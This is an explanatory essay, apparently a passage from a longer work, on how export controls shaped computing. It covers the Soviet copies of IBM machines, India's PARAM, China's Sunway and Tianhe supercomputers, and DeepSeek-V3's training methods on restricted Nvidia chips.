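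The ban on computers for French weapons work was still in force in 1975, when two of Henry Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, described the resulting confusion in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. The French had already ordered a Control Data 7600 after encouraging signals from Washington, and IBM was objecting strongly because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger recommended an exception the next year. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he wrote that a refusal might force the French to combine several less advanced American computers that they already had. It would not stop their programme, but it "may slow that process somewhat". He expected a refusal to redirect the French work somewhat and slow it a little, and thought neither effect was worth a quarrel with an ally.

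### What CoCom barred

The Soviet Union faced a much broader embargo. The United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, and each member enforced the agreed lists with its own export licences. CoCom managed the flow of computing technology across the Iron Curtain for 45 years, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Computers were among the items it controlled most tightly, as Cappiello (2010) notes in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on the controls of the 1960s.

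CoCom let some computers through. The Soviet Union received its first Western machine, a British Elliott 802, in 1959. Several of its allies later bought small and medium-sized IBM computers legally, with the software and the right to join IBM's main user group. The most powerful machines were the hardest to get. In 1977 the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million Control Data Cyber 76, which the Soviet Union had spent three years trying to buy, officially for weather forecasting. Time magazine reported that the Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million operations per second, compared with 1.5 million for the top model in the main Soviet range, a machine not yet in use. The limits rose over time. *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, August 1990) reported a licence for six Control Data mainframes, the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union.

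### From original machines to IBM copies

Soviet computing started well. Engineers began building the MESM, a stored-program electronic computer, in 1948 and had it running in 1951. It was the first in continental Europe, after Britain completed one in 1949 and the United States in 1950. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979), the fullest contemporary survey, calls the MESM an important achievement, close to the state of the art.

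The BESM-6, in production from 1965, was the best-known later design. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in Soviet serial production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much less powerful than the CDC 6600, which had come out a year or two earlier and was the model the French Commission bought. Slow, inadequate memory and unreliable tape drives and printers limited the BESM-6 further. The Soviet Union built just over 150 in 12 years. The design was not wholly original, since it shared many features with the British Atlas. Goodman thought that the Elbrus, a later series of large scientific machines, followed the design of an American Burroughs computer.

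By the early 1960s, Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping as well as science. For that they needed a compatible family, a range of small to large machines that could all run the same programs, so that an enterprise that outgrew its computer could buy a bigger one without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and unsuited to handling business data, and factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them. IBM announced a compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

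In December 1967 the Soviet government announced a new family of computers, the Unified System, usually called Ryad. The Soviet Union and its allies argued about whether to design it themselves, partly out of national pride. East Germany, which was already copying IBM's System/360, wanted Ryad to be compatible with it, and prevailed. Compatibility would let the Soviet bloc use software that had taken IBM and its customers several billion dollars and tens of thousands of years of work to develop. Goodman saw no effective way for the West to withhold that software, because thousands of IBM users around the world already had it. The CIA judged that IBM's technical information had helped the Ryad developers more than the IBM hardware they acquired.

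Goodman calls the result "functional duplication". Ryad computers used the same instructions as IBM's and could run IBM software, but Soviet-bloc engineers designed the circuits and manufacturing methods themselves. This took them as long as IBM had taken to develop the original.

### Was copying a form of redirection?

Whether the embargo redirected Soviet computing depends on what the Soviet Union would have done without it. It might have kept designing its own machines, but even companies with free access to IBM's products copied the System/360. RCA did so in the United States, and Japanese firms did so most successfully, because compatibility made it easier to win over IBM's customers. Soviet planners would have wanted IBM's software even without CoCom.

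Without the embargo, the Soviet Union would plausibly have bought or licensed more Western computers. The Hungarian member of the Ryad family, for instance, was derived from a small French computer that was a licensed American design. The embargo probably led the Soviet Union to copy some machines it would otherwise have bought or licensed, but it is much less likely to have made Soviet engineers copy machines instead of designing their own.

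Cappiello argues that the Soviet turn to foreign designs followed a loosening of the controls. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet leadership moved resources from domestic computer research to foreign machines and licences. The order of events fits this argument, but Goodman dates the first Soviet work on computers with the System/360's instruction set to 1966 or 1967, and the Ural's failure had already discredited the domestic alternative. The loosening may only have encouraged a decision that the Soviet leadership was already moving towards.

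Some Soviet specialists regretted the decision to copy IBM. Cappiello quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". For users, however, Ryad was a big improvement. Disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters became generally available for the first time. But a country that copies finished products has to wait for the leader to finish them. When IBM brought out the System/370, the Soviet bloc began work on a second Ryad series to match it. The CIA expected this policy to increase the lag.

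In the 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet engineers often divided a microprocessor among several simpler chips. For some types of chip, no Western or Japanese company did this, because it was inefficient. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributes the practice to weak manufacturing, as Soviet factories struggled to make a whole processor on one chip. Western controls on chipmaking equipment may have contributed to that weakness. If so, the practice is a better example of redirection than Ryad.

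### How far behind?

Dates in Goodman's survey give the first two gaps below, and the CIA's assessments give the others.

| Period | Comparison | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer, behind Britain | about 2 years |
| 1964 | Transistor version of the M-20, the most important early Soviet model, behind the first large commercial transistor computer | about 6 years |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | about 7 years |
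| Mid-1980s | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Mid-1980s | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Mid-1980s | Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| Mid-1980s | Magnetic disks | about 10 years |

These gaps compare different products, so they do not form a single trend. Most also measure only the time between each side's first delivery of an equivalent product, which understates the Soviet lag. The CIA wrote in 1985 that counting quality and production volume would add at least several more years. Soviet microprocessor production, for example, was probably 100 to 1,000 times smaller than that of the non-communist world. The CIA also expected the American lead to grow for the rest of the decade.

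### Planning, quality and demand

Much of the lag came from Soviet choices. Goodman argues that the Soviet Union deliberately kept its distance from the American-led computer industry, partly to develop its own capability in a strategic technology. It had no equivalent of the American firms that sold cash registers and punchcard machines and went on to sell computers to the same customers. The Soviet military could have had better computers earlier if it had pressed for them, but they were not a high priority. Soviet factories produced perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series in about four. Soviet travel restrictions also kept the country's specialists from going abroad and learning from Western colleagues who would have shared what they knew.

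Central planning made things worse. A computer factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made, so managers gave less attention to printers and disk drives, even though a processor was of little use without them. A shortage of machines was not the Soviet Union's main problem, because by 1979, Goodman writes, it was producing more computers than it could properly support in the field.

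The Soviet Union could not always make good use of the Western-bloc technology it did get. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which militaries value because it resists radiation. The company itself had stopped making this memory the same year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's 1985 assessment reports that the equipment worked and that the problem was the low quality of Soviet metals.

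The CIA attributed the Soviet lag to planning, secrecy, production quotas, poor incentives, feuding ministries and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. It did not list the embargo, but that omission is not conclusive, because the CIA was explaining why the Soviet Union trailed the United States, not estimating what it would have achieved with free trade. In the same assessment, the CIA expected complete factories or detailed production know-how from abroad to narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily, which implies that withholding them had some effect.

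Western Europe is a rough comparison. Its companies could buy American components, license American designs and hire American-trained staff, yet by the mid-1960s the American lead over them was overwhelming too. So the embargo cannot be the main reason the Soviet Union failed to build an industry like IBM's. It made more difference to Soviet users than to Soviet manufacturers, because a Soviet laboratory or bank usually had to take what Soviet-bloc factories made, while a French one could rely on IBM even as French manufacturers struggled.

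Cappiello thinks the embargo mattered more, and that American policymakers underestimated how much it widened the gap. But she attributes the decisive damage to the Soviet decision to abandon domestic research. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the damage the embargo itself caused.

Whatever its size, the effect probably fell mostly on users the West was less concerned about. The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, and that everyone else would face shortages and delays. A government that decides who gets scarce computers can protect its weapons programmes and leave ordinary factories and offices short.

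### Did scarcity make Soviet programmers more economical?

Goodman's survey supports a limited version of the common claim that Soviet programmers and mathematicians learned to get more out of computers because theirs were weak. Soviet programmers wrote most of their software in machine language, the computer's own numerical instructions, until the early 1970s. Western programmers increasingly used languages closer to English and mathematics, which a program then translated into machine language. On a Soviet computer, a good translation program could fill most of the memory, so scientists and engineers managed every memory location themselves and had to keep their programs compact.

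Programming in machine language saved memory, but it was hardly induced innovation. It was the older technique, and Soviet programmers kept using it because the newer one did not fit in their computers' memory. The work took them longer as a result, whereas American companies had plenty of memory and used it to save programmers' time.

These savings also had drawbacks. Programs in machine language are hard to read and correct, and they work only on the type of computer they were written for. Soviet users also had to maintain their own hardware, and many modified it so much that they could not share software even with owners of the same model. Goodman describes the result as "isolated pockets" of programs. People without technical training could not use the computers, and programmers gained little experience of building large systems.

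A comparison showing that Soviet programs used fewer operations than Western ones to solve the same problem would be better evidence for the strong claim, but Goodman offers none. He credits individual Soviet scientists with imaginative ideas, mostly theoretical, but with no major practical contributions. Soviet mathematics was strong, but it was already strong before computers existed. Leonid Kantorovich, for example, worked out the basis of linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources, in 1939.

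## Supercomputers refused to India and China

American embargoes did not lead France or the Soviet Union to a new kind of computer. India and China look like better examples of redirection, because each unveiled a supercomputer with a different architecture within a few years of an American refusal. The refusal seems to have prompted India's engineers to pursue a different architecture, but China's engineers had already been pursuing one for years.

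### India asks for a Cray

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. The United States worried that such a powerful machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and would sell India only the one-processor X-MP/14.

Indian accounts usually describe this as a flat refusal. Kuvelkar writes in *C-DAC's PARAM* (2019) that America denied India a Cray for weather forecasting, and that India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build its own supercomputer. The institute had three years and 300 million rupees, a little over $20 million at the time. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the target was a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion operations per second, with three or four large applications running. In a popular history published by The Better India, C-DAC's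 director, Vijay Bhatkar, promised the prime minister that the whole effort, including the institute, would cost less than a Cray.

### One fast processor or many slow ones

Cray's computers of the time were vector machines. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The numbers pass through its circuits as if on an assembly line, so it can finish a result on almost every tick of its clock. Cray built one or a few such processors from expensive custom circuits and connected them to a single, very fast memory.

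A massively parallel computer divides the work among hundreds or thousands of ordinary processors, each with its own memory. To forecast the weather, it can cut the map into squares and give one to each processor. After every step, the processors send the values at the edges of their squares to their neighbours. This works well when there is a lot to calculate within each square and little to send. Otherwise the processors spend much of their time waiting for each other. Programmers also have to plan how to divide the work and what the processors send each other, whereas a Cray's software could often speed up an ordinary program automatically.

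India could not make circuits like Cray's, but it could buy ordinary processors. C-DAC built its first machine, the PARAM 8000, from transputers, which were chips from the British company Inmos that combined a processor with communication links so that engineers could easily wire many together. C-DAC delivered a 64-processor PARAM in August 1991. A 256-processor version had a theoretical peak of one gigaflop but was slower in practice.

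That works out at about four million operations per second for each transputer, compared with about 200 million for one Cray X-MP processor. In theory, the 64-processor PARAM matched the Cray that Washington had let India buy, but only on programs that divided neatly into 64 parts. PARAM also needed a host computer, which could be a PC, a Sun workstation or a MicroVAX, all American designs.

Without the American limits, India would probably have bought the larger Cray and had less reason to found C-DAC. The refusal therefore redirected Indian money and engineers, but India did not have to invent the architecture. British and American companies were already selling massively parallel computers, some built from transputers, and by the end of the 1990s massively parallel designs dominated supercomputing everywhere. India adopted the design early, and could do so only because it could import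 the transputers.

Over the next decade, C-DAC learned to build and program large computers, but it did not make their processors. Down To Earth's *India's latest supercomputer* (1995) reported that C-DAC designed the PARAM 9000, which it showed in Washington in 1994, so that users would no longer depend on one type of chip. The PARAM Padma of 2002 used IBM processors. Its peak speed was about one teraflop, a thousand times the original target, but the fastest computer of that year, Japan's Earth Simulator, ran at about 36 teraflops. In 2022, C-DAC's fastest machine used Nvidia chips and ranked 163rd in the world. India could build supercomputers after being refused one, but only because it could still buy foreign processors.

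### Intel's chips for Tianhe-2

China's Tianhe-2 led the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest computers, from June 2013 to November 2015. The list is published every June and November and ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of linear equations. Operators choose whether to submit a result. Tianhe-2 scored 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion operations per second. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, built it largely around Intel's Xeon Phi, an accelerator chip with dozens of simple cores. Many observers expected NUDT to install a newer Xeon Phi. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the upgrade would have taken Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflops.

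In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship these chips to Chinese supercomputing projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied, and the department turned it down that autumn. In February 2015 the US Department of Commerce (2015) put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, its export blacklist, saying that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

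In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score. All its processors were Chinese, so the ban appeared to have backfired.

### Which chips came first

TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, belonged to the ShenWei family, which was much older than the ban. Sunway BlueLight, an earlier supercomputer built by the same organisation, had gone into service in 2011 with third-generation ShenWei chips.

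Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, report that the Chinese government's 863 Program, a long-running fund for high technology, supported TaihuLight. They were already writing software on a pilot system about a year before they submitted their paper in May 2016, so the pilot system was running by about the spring of 2015. That was only a few months after the blacklisting, far too soon for engineers to have designed a new 260-core processor in response. Feldman also thinks the embargo probably made no difference to TaihuLight's schedule.

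The ban did change the plans for Tianhe-2. In his September 2016 talk *International HPC Activities*, Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who introduced Linpack and co-founded the TOP500, expected NUDT to upgrade the machine in 2017 with Chinese processors and a Chinese accelerator. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared on the TOP500 in June 2018 with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Its theoretical peak was about 100 petaflops, and it scored 61 petaflops on Linpack. The refusal redirected NUDT to a Chinese accelerator and, if Feldman is right that the Intel upgrade would have come well before TaihuLight, also delayed NUDT by more than two years.

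For China as a whole, the loss was smaller, because TaihuLight was nearly ready when the United States closed the Intel route. This fits Commey's model, in which closing one route causes little delay if another is about to succeed. But a weapons designer with access only to Tianhe-2 would still have had to wait.

The refusal also hardened Chinese policy. Dongarra summed up the new attitude as "Anything but from the US" and noted that the latest five-year plan called for an exascale computer, capable of a billion billion operations per second, without American chips. He counted three Chinese efforts, at ShenWei, NUDT and Sugon. Sugon, a computer maker linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, seemed to be turning to processors based on designs from AMD, Intel's American rival. By June 2019 American officials had begun to restrict the alternatives as well. That month, according to the law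 firm Winston & Strawn, the United States blacklisted Sugon, three related entities and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology.

### A chip designed for arithmetic

The SW26010 has 260 cores in four groups. Each group has one full-featured core for management and communication and 64 simpler cores for calculation. Fu and colleagues explain that the designers wanted to maximize total computing power while keeping the cores as simple as possible.

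Most processors have caches, small fast memories that automatically keep recently used data close to the cores. Instead of a data cache, each of the SW26010's computing cores has a 64-kilobyte scratchpad, and the programmer has to write instructions to move data in and out of it. Leaving out the caches saved space and simplified the chip. Although the chip used a 28-nanometre process, which was no longer the most advanced, its peak speed of about three teraflops was similar to that of Intel's newest Xeon Phi, Knights Landing.

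TaihuLight's memory was much slower. Its SW26010 chip could fetch 136.5 gigabytes per second from ordinary DDR3 memory, while Intel's Knights Landing had faster memory built into its package and could fetch about 490. Dongarra calculated that the Chinese chip could do 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, compared with 7 for Intel's. A number in the standard scientific format takes up eight bytes, so a program had to do about 180 operations on every number it fetched to run the SW26010 at full speed, compared with about 56 on the Intel chip.

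TaihuLight also had slightly less total memory than Japan's K computer, which had about a ninth of its Linpack speed. The small memory helped keep TaihuLight's electricity use down to 15.4 megawatts, less than Tianhe-2's 17.8.

These choices made more work for programmers. Existing programs would usually run on TaihuLight, but only on the four management cores of each chip, and slowly. To use the other 256 cores, programmers had to restructure their code. Ten people worked on one atmospheric model, whose code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. The centre in Wuxi employed 20 people to help users with such work. By September 2016, 35 applications were running on the machine, six of them at full scale.

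### What the weak memory cost

Linpack flatters a machine like TaihuLight because it does many operations on each number it fetches. Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories therefore designed a second test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG). It solves equations in which most of the entries are zero, as they are in many simulations of fluids and heat. The computer does only a few operations on each number before it needs the next one, so the score depends mostly on how fast it can move data. The results published by HPCG (2016) in June of that year put TaihuLight third:

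| Computer | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 0.580 | 1.7% |
| K computer | 10.5 | 0.554 | 5.3% |
| TaihuLight | 93.0 | 0.371 | 0.4% |

TaihuLight had almost three times Tianhe-2's Linpack score but less than two thirds of its HPCG score. The five-year-old K computer also scored much higher than TaihuLight on HPCG.

The Japanese machine Oakforest-PACS is an even better comparison. It started up in late 2016 with 8,208 Knights Landing chips, the generation of Xeon Phi that Tianhe-2 might have received. Each chip had almost exactly the same peak speed as an SW26010. In the November 2016 HPCG ranking, Oakforest-PACS came third with 0.385 petaflops, just ahead of TaihuLight, which had 40,960 chips. On this kind of work, China needed at least five of its own chips to match one of Intel's.

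This is a good measure of the performance lost by building with Chinese chips instead of American ones, but not of the performance lost to the refusal, because TaihuLight's designers had chosen their chip before it. It is also close to a worst case. The developers of HPCG describe their benchmark and Linpack as "bookends", with most real programs somewhere between them. Three programs written for TaihuLight became finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for supercomputer applications, and two of them sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, about a quarter to a third of the machine's peak. The weak memory therefore did not cripple programs that experts had carefully adapted to it. Feldman reports that Dongarra, who had reservations about the design, concluded that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine".

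### China leaves the TOP500

In June 2016 China had about a third of the systems on the TOP500, but over the next few years it stopped submitting its best machines. Published accounts date the withdrawal anywhere from 2017 to 2023, partly because it was gradual. In 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the work told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely". China still had 173 older systems on the list, more than any other country, the newspaper reported in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

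By then China had probably built the world's first exascale computers. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in late 2021 that OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and NUDT's Tianhe-3 had both passed an exaflop on Linpack that March. Both machines used Chinese processors. The first American exascale machine, Frontier, did not appear on the list until 2022.

The reported Linpack scores came from unofficial sources, but the machines were not secret. Their developers described scientific work on them in papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, and a team that used OceanLight to simulate a quantum computer won it in 2021. According to Asia Financial's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a later paper gave the new Sunway machine's core count as 39 million, about four times Frontier's. Dongarra told Chik, in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that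 "we know they exist" but that nobody had officially submitted anything.

Most explanations for the secrecy start with American sanctions. The scientist who spoke to the South China Morning Post blamed "trade frictions", and the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote that companies that ranked highly on the list risked being blacklisted. By 2022 the United States had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese entities connected with supercomputing, including the Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that sanctions often followed Chinese announcements of new machines. They think this pattern probably caused the secrecy, which may since have spread to AI data centres.

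The Next Platform also heard other theories. China may have expected Frontier to overtake its machines within months, so that first place would have meant little, or the government may have wanted to keep its rivals guessing. One source's remarks suggested that China first decided to keep quiet before the reported test runs in March 2021. If so, the next American restrictions, which came that April, cannot have prompted the decision. Fear of further sanctions still could have, because the blacklistings of 2015 and 2019 had given China reason to expect more.

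Direct testimony also supports the sanctions theory. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results and that the aim was to avoid American attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. China's own top 100 list also left out the exascale machines, as insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) points out.

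The prize papers gave outsiders some idea of what the machines could do, but mostly on problems the developers had chosen because they ran well. Without official Linpack and HPCG scores, nobody outside China could repeat the comparison that had revealed TaihuLight's weak memory. For about five years, outsiders found it hard to tell how much performance Chinese designers were still giving up by using their own chips.

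### LineShine

China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. Its new entry, LineShine in Shenzhen, scored 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, ahead of the previous leader, the American machine El Capitan, at 1.809. LineShine kept the lead in November, but China's other entries had dwindled by then. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones.

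LineShine leads the HPCG ranking, a test on which TaihuLight did badly, with 22.0 petaflops to El Capitan's 17.4. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), its LX2 processor has high-bandwidth memory in the same package and can fetch about four terabytes per second, about 30 times as much as TaihuLight's SW26010. The LX2's peak speed is only about 20 times as high, so it has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed.

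LineShine is weaker at the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use, in which each number takes up fewer bits. It came fourth on a benchmark for this kind of work, with 7.9 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. The TOP500 (2026) announcement attributes this to the lack of separate accelerators for low-precision work. According to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), details presented with the results show that LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because American controls still cover the tools for making them. The fastest AI systems are not on the TOP500 list, because most of the companies that own them do not submit results. LineShine is therefore strong evidence that China can build a leading scientific computer without American processors, but weak evidence about its position in AI.

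Nobody has fully explained why China submitted this machine after hiding the others. Tom's Hardware suggests that an all-Chinese design leaves Washington with no Western parts to cut off, and that a project reportedly built without public money was politically safer to reveal. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls are useless. The operators still did not say who designed the LX2, though one research firm attributes it to Huawei, or which factory made it and by what process. American officials would need to know the factory and process to judge whether their controls on chipmaking were working.

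## DeepSeek and the methods built for restricted Nvidia chips

China's supercomputer builders switched to Chinese processors, but most Chinese AI companies kept using Nvidia's chips, including weaker versions designed to stay within the export limits. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 of these weaker chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the company put the cost of training at only $5.6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had forced Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek described those methods in unusual detail, so it is possible to check how much each had to do with the controls.

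### A hedge fund's chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund had set up a separate company because its large models were not directly related to finance. A year later, the journalist Lily Yu wrote that High-Flyer had been the only company outside the tech giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's best AI chip until 2022. High-Flyer bought them before the October 2022 rules barred the A100 from China, so DeepSeek started with a stock of chips that the controls did not affect.

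When High-Flyer could still buy any Nvidia chip, it saved money by choosing a cheaper version of the A100 that lacked the fast chip-to-chip links of Nvidia's top servers. Its engineers wrote software to make up for the slower connections, and later reported that their cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's own servers at half the cost. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper about its hardware, presents V3 as a continuation of this work. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had experience with slow links before American rules made them compulsory.

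### What the H800 lacked

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high computing power with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by modifying its top chip, the H100, to make the H800 for the Chinese market. It cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the chips within a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also weakened the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not for AI. The H800 did the calculations in AI training as fast as the H100 and had the same amount of memory. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and the US government banned its export to China that October, so Chinese companies had only months to buy it legally.

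Slow links matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and the chips that share it constantly exchange intermediate results. The 400 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, so each H800 could send at most 200 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its server, and about 160 in practice. Data for chips in other servers had to go through a network card that sent at most 50 gigabytes per second.

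Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek put eight of these network cards in each server to compensate for the slower NVLink. But Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight equally fast cards, so American labs using H100s had the same slow connections between servers. Only the slow connections *within* a server were specific to the H800.

### Using fewer parameters for each token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

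The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers have 257 experts, one of which processes every token. A router calculates how well each of the other 256 matches the token, picks the best eight, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches.

Routers tend to send most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the chips holding the other experts idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relies mostly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how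 much weight their outputs get.

A mixture of experts reduces calculation but not memory, because any token might use any of the 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, and one H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smallest group of chips DeepSeek used to generate answers had 320.

### Compressing the memory cache

When a model writes an answer, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token: keys, which it uses to measure how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information to pass on. This store, called the cache, grows with every token.

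V3 has 128 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, and each uses 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value. Ordinary attention would therefore store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention multiplies the token's representation by a learned matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers. The model stores those, plus 64 more that encode the token's position, and computes the keys and values from them when needed.

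V3 therefore caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 70 kilobytes per token. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes of cache and Llama needs 66 gigabytes.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory, twice as fast, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. Software scales these values to cover the largest number in a group. A single very large number can therefore space them so widely that the small numbers in the group round to zero.

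DeepSeek reduced the problem by dividing the numbers into small groups, each with its own scale. It used groups of 128 for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters. The chip also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in a preliminary test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the routers. In trials on smaller models, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

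### Moving less data and hiding the rest

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel between servers to reach their experts. Without countermeasures, the chips training V3 would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the chips that hold its experts. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would cross the network eight times, so the limit halves the worst case. DeepSeek also converted the tokens' data to 8-bit values before sending it to the experts, which halved that traffic.

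DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to keep its chips calculating during most of the remaining communication. It divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line, and fed in batches of text from both ends. While the data from one batch are travelling, each chip calculates on another batch. The drawbacks are that each chip must reserve 20 of its 132 processor cores for handling the traffic and must store two copies of its share of the parameters.

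DeepSeek also avoided a common technique called tensor parallelism, which splits each large multiplication among several chips in the same server. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, and Zhao and colleagues write that the H800's slow NVLink made this inefficient for training. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more data, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

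### How much compute V3 used

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token: two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reports that this stage, called pre-training, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the total operations by the chip-seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second, so V3's pre-training ran at 35 percent of the peak.

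Zhao and colleagues measured 39 or 44 percent of the chip's peak, depending on how they counted. The 39 percent figure includes comparisons between tokens, which the rule of thumb leaves out and which raise the count from 222 to 250 billion operations per token. The 44 percent figure also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. All three percentages somewhat overstate V3's efficiency, because it did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, the 39 percent figure falls to 19 percent.

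DeepSeek's V3 took far less chip time to train than Llama 3.1 405B, almost entirely because it did fewer calculations per token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts all of V3's training at 2.788 million H800-hours and Llama's at 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, though Llama performed about as well or worse. Both companies used about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama needed 2,448 billion operations for each token, almost ten times as many as V3. That difference is mostly due to V3's mixture of experts. The 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling kept a design with so much communication from running slowly on H800s, but they did not make the chips much faster than Meta's.

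Llama is also an easy model to beat on cost because Meta chose a very large dense design. V3's savings would have been smaller compared with an American mixture-of-experts model.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The widely cited cost of training V3, about $5.6 million, is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers about 57 days on 2,048 chips, including the later stages that taught V3 to handle long texts and answer questions. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of the cluster, and the cost of developing R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

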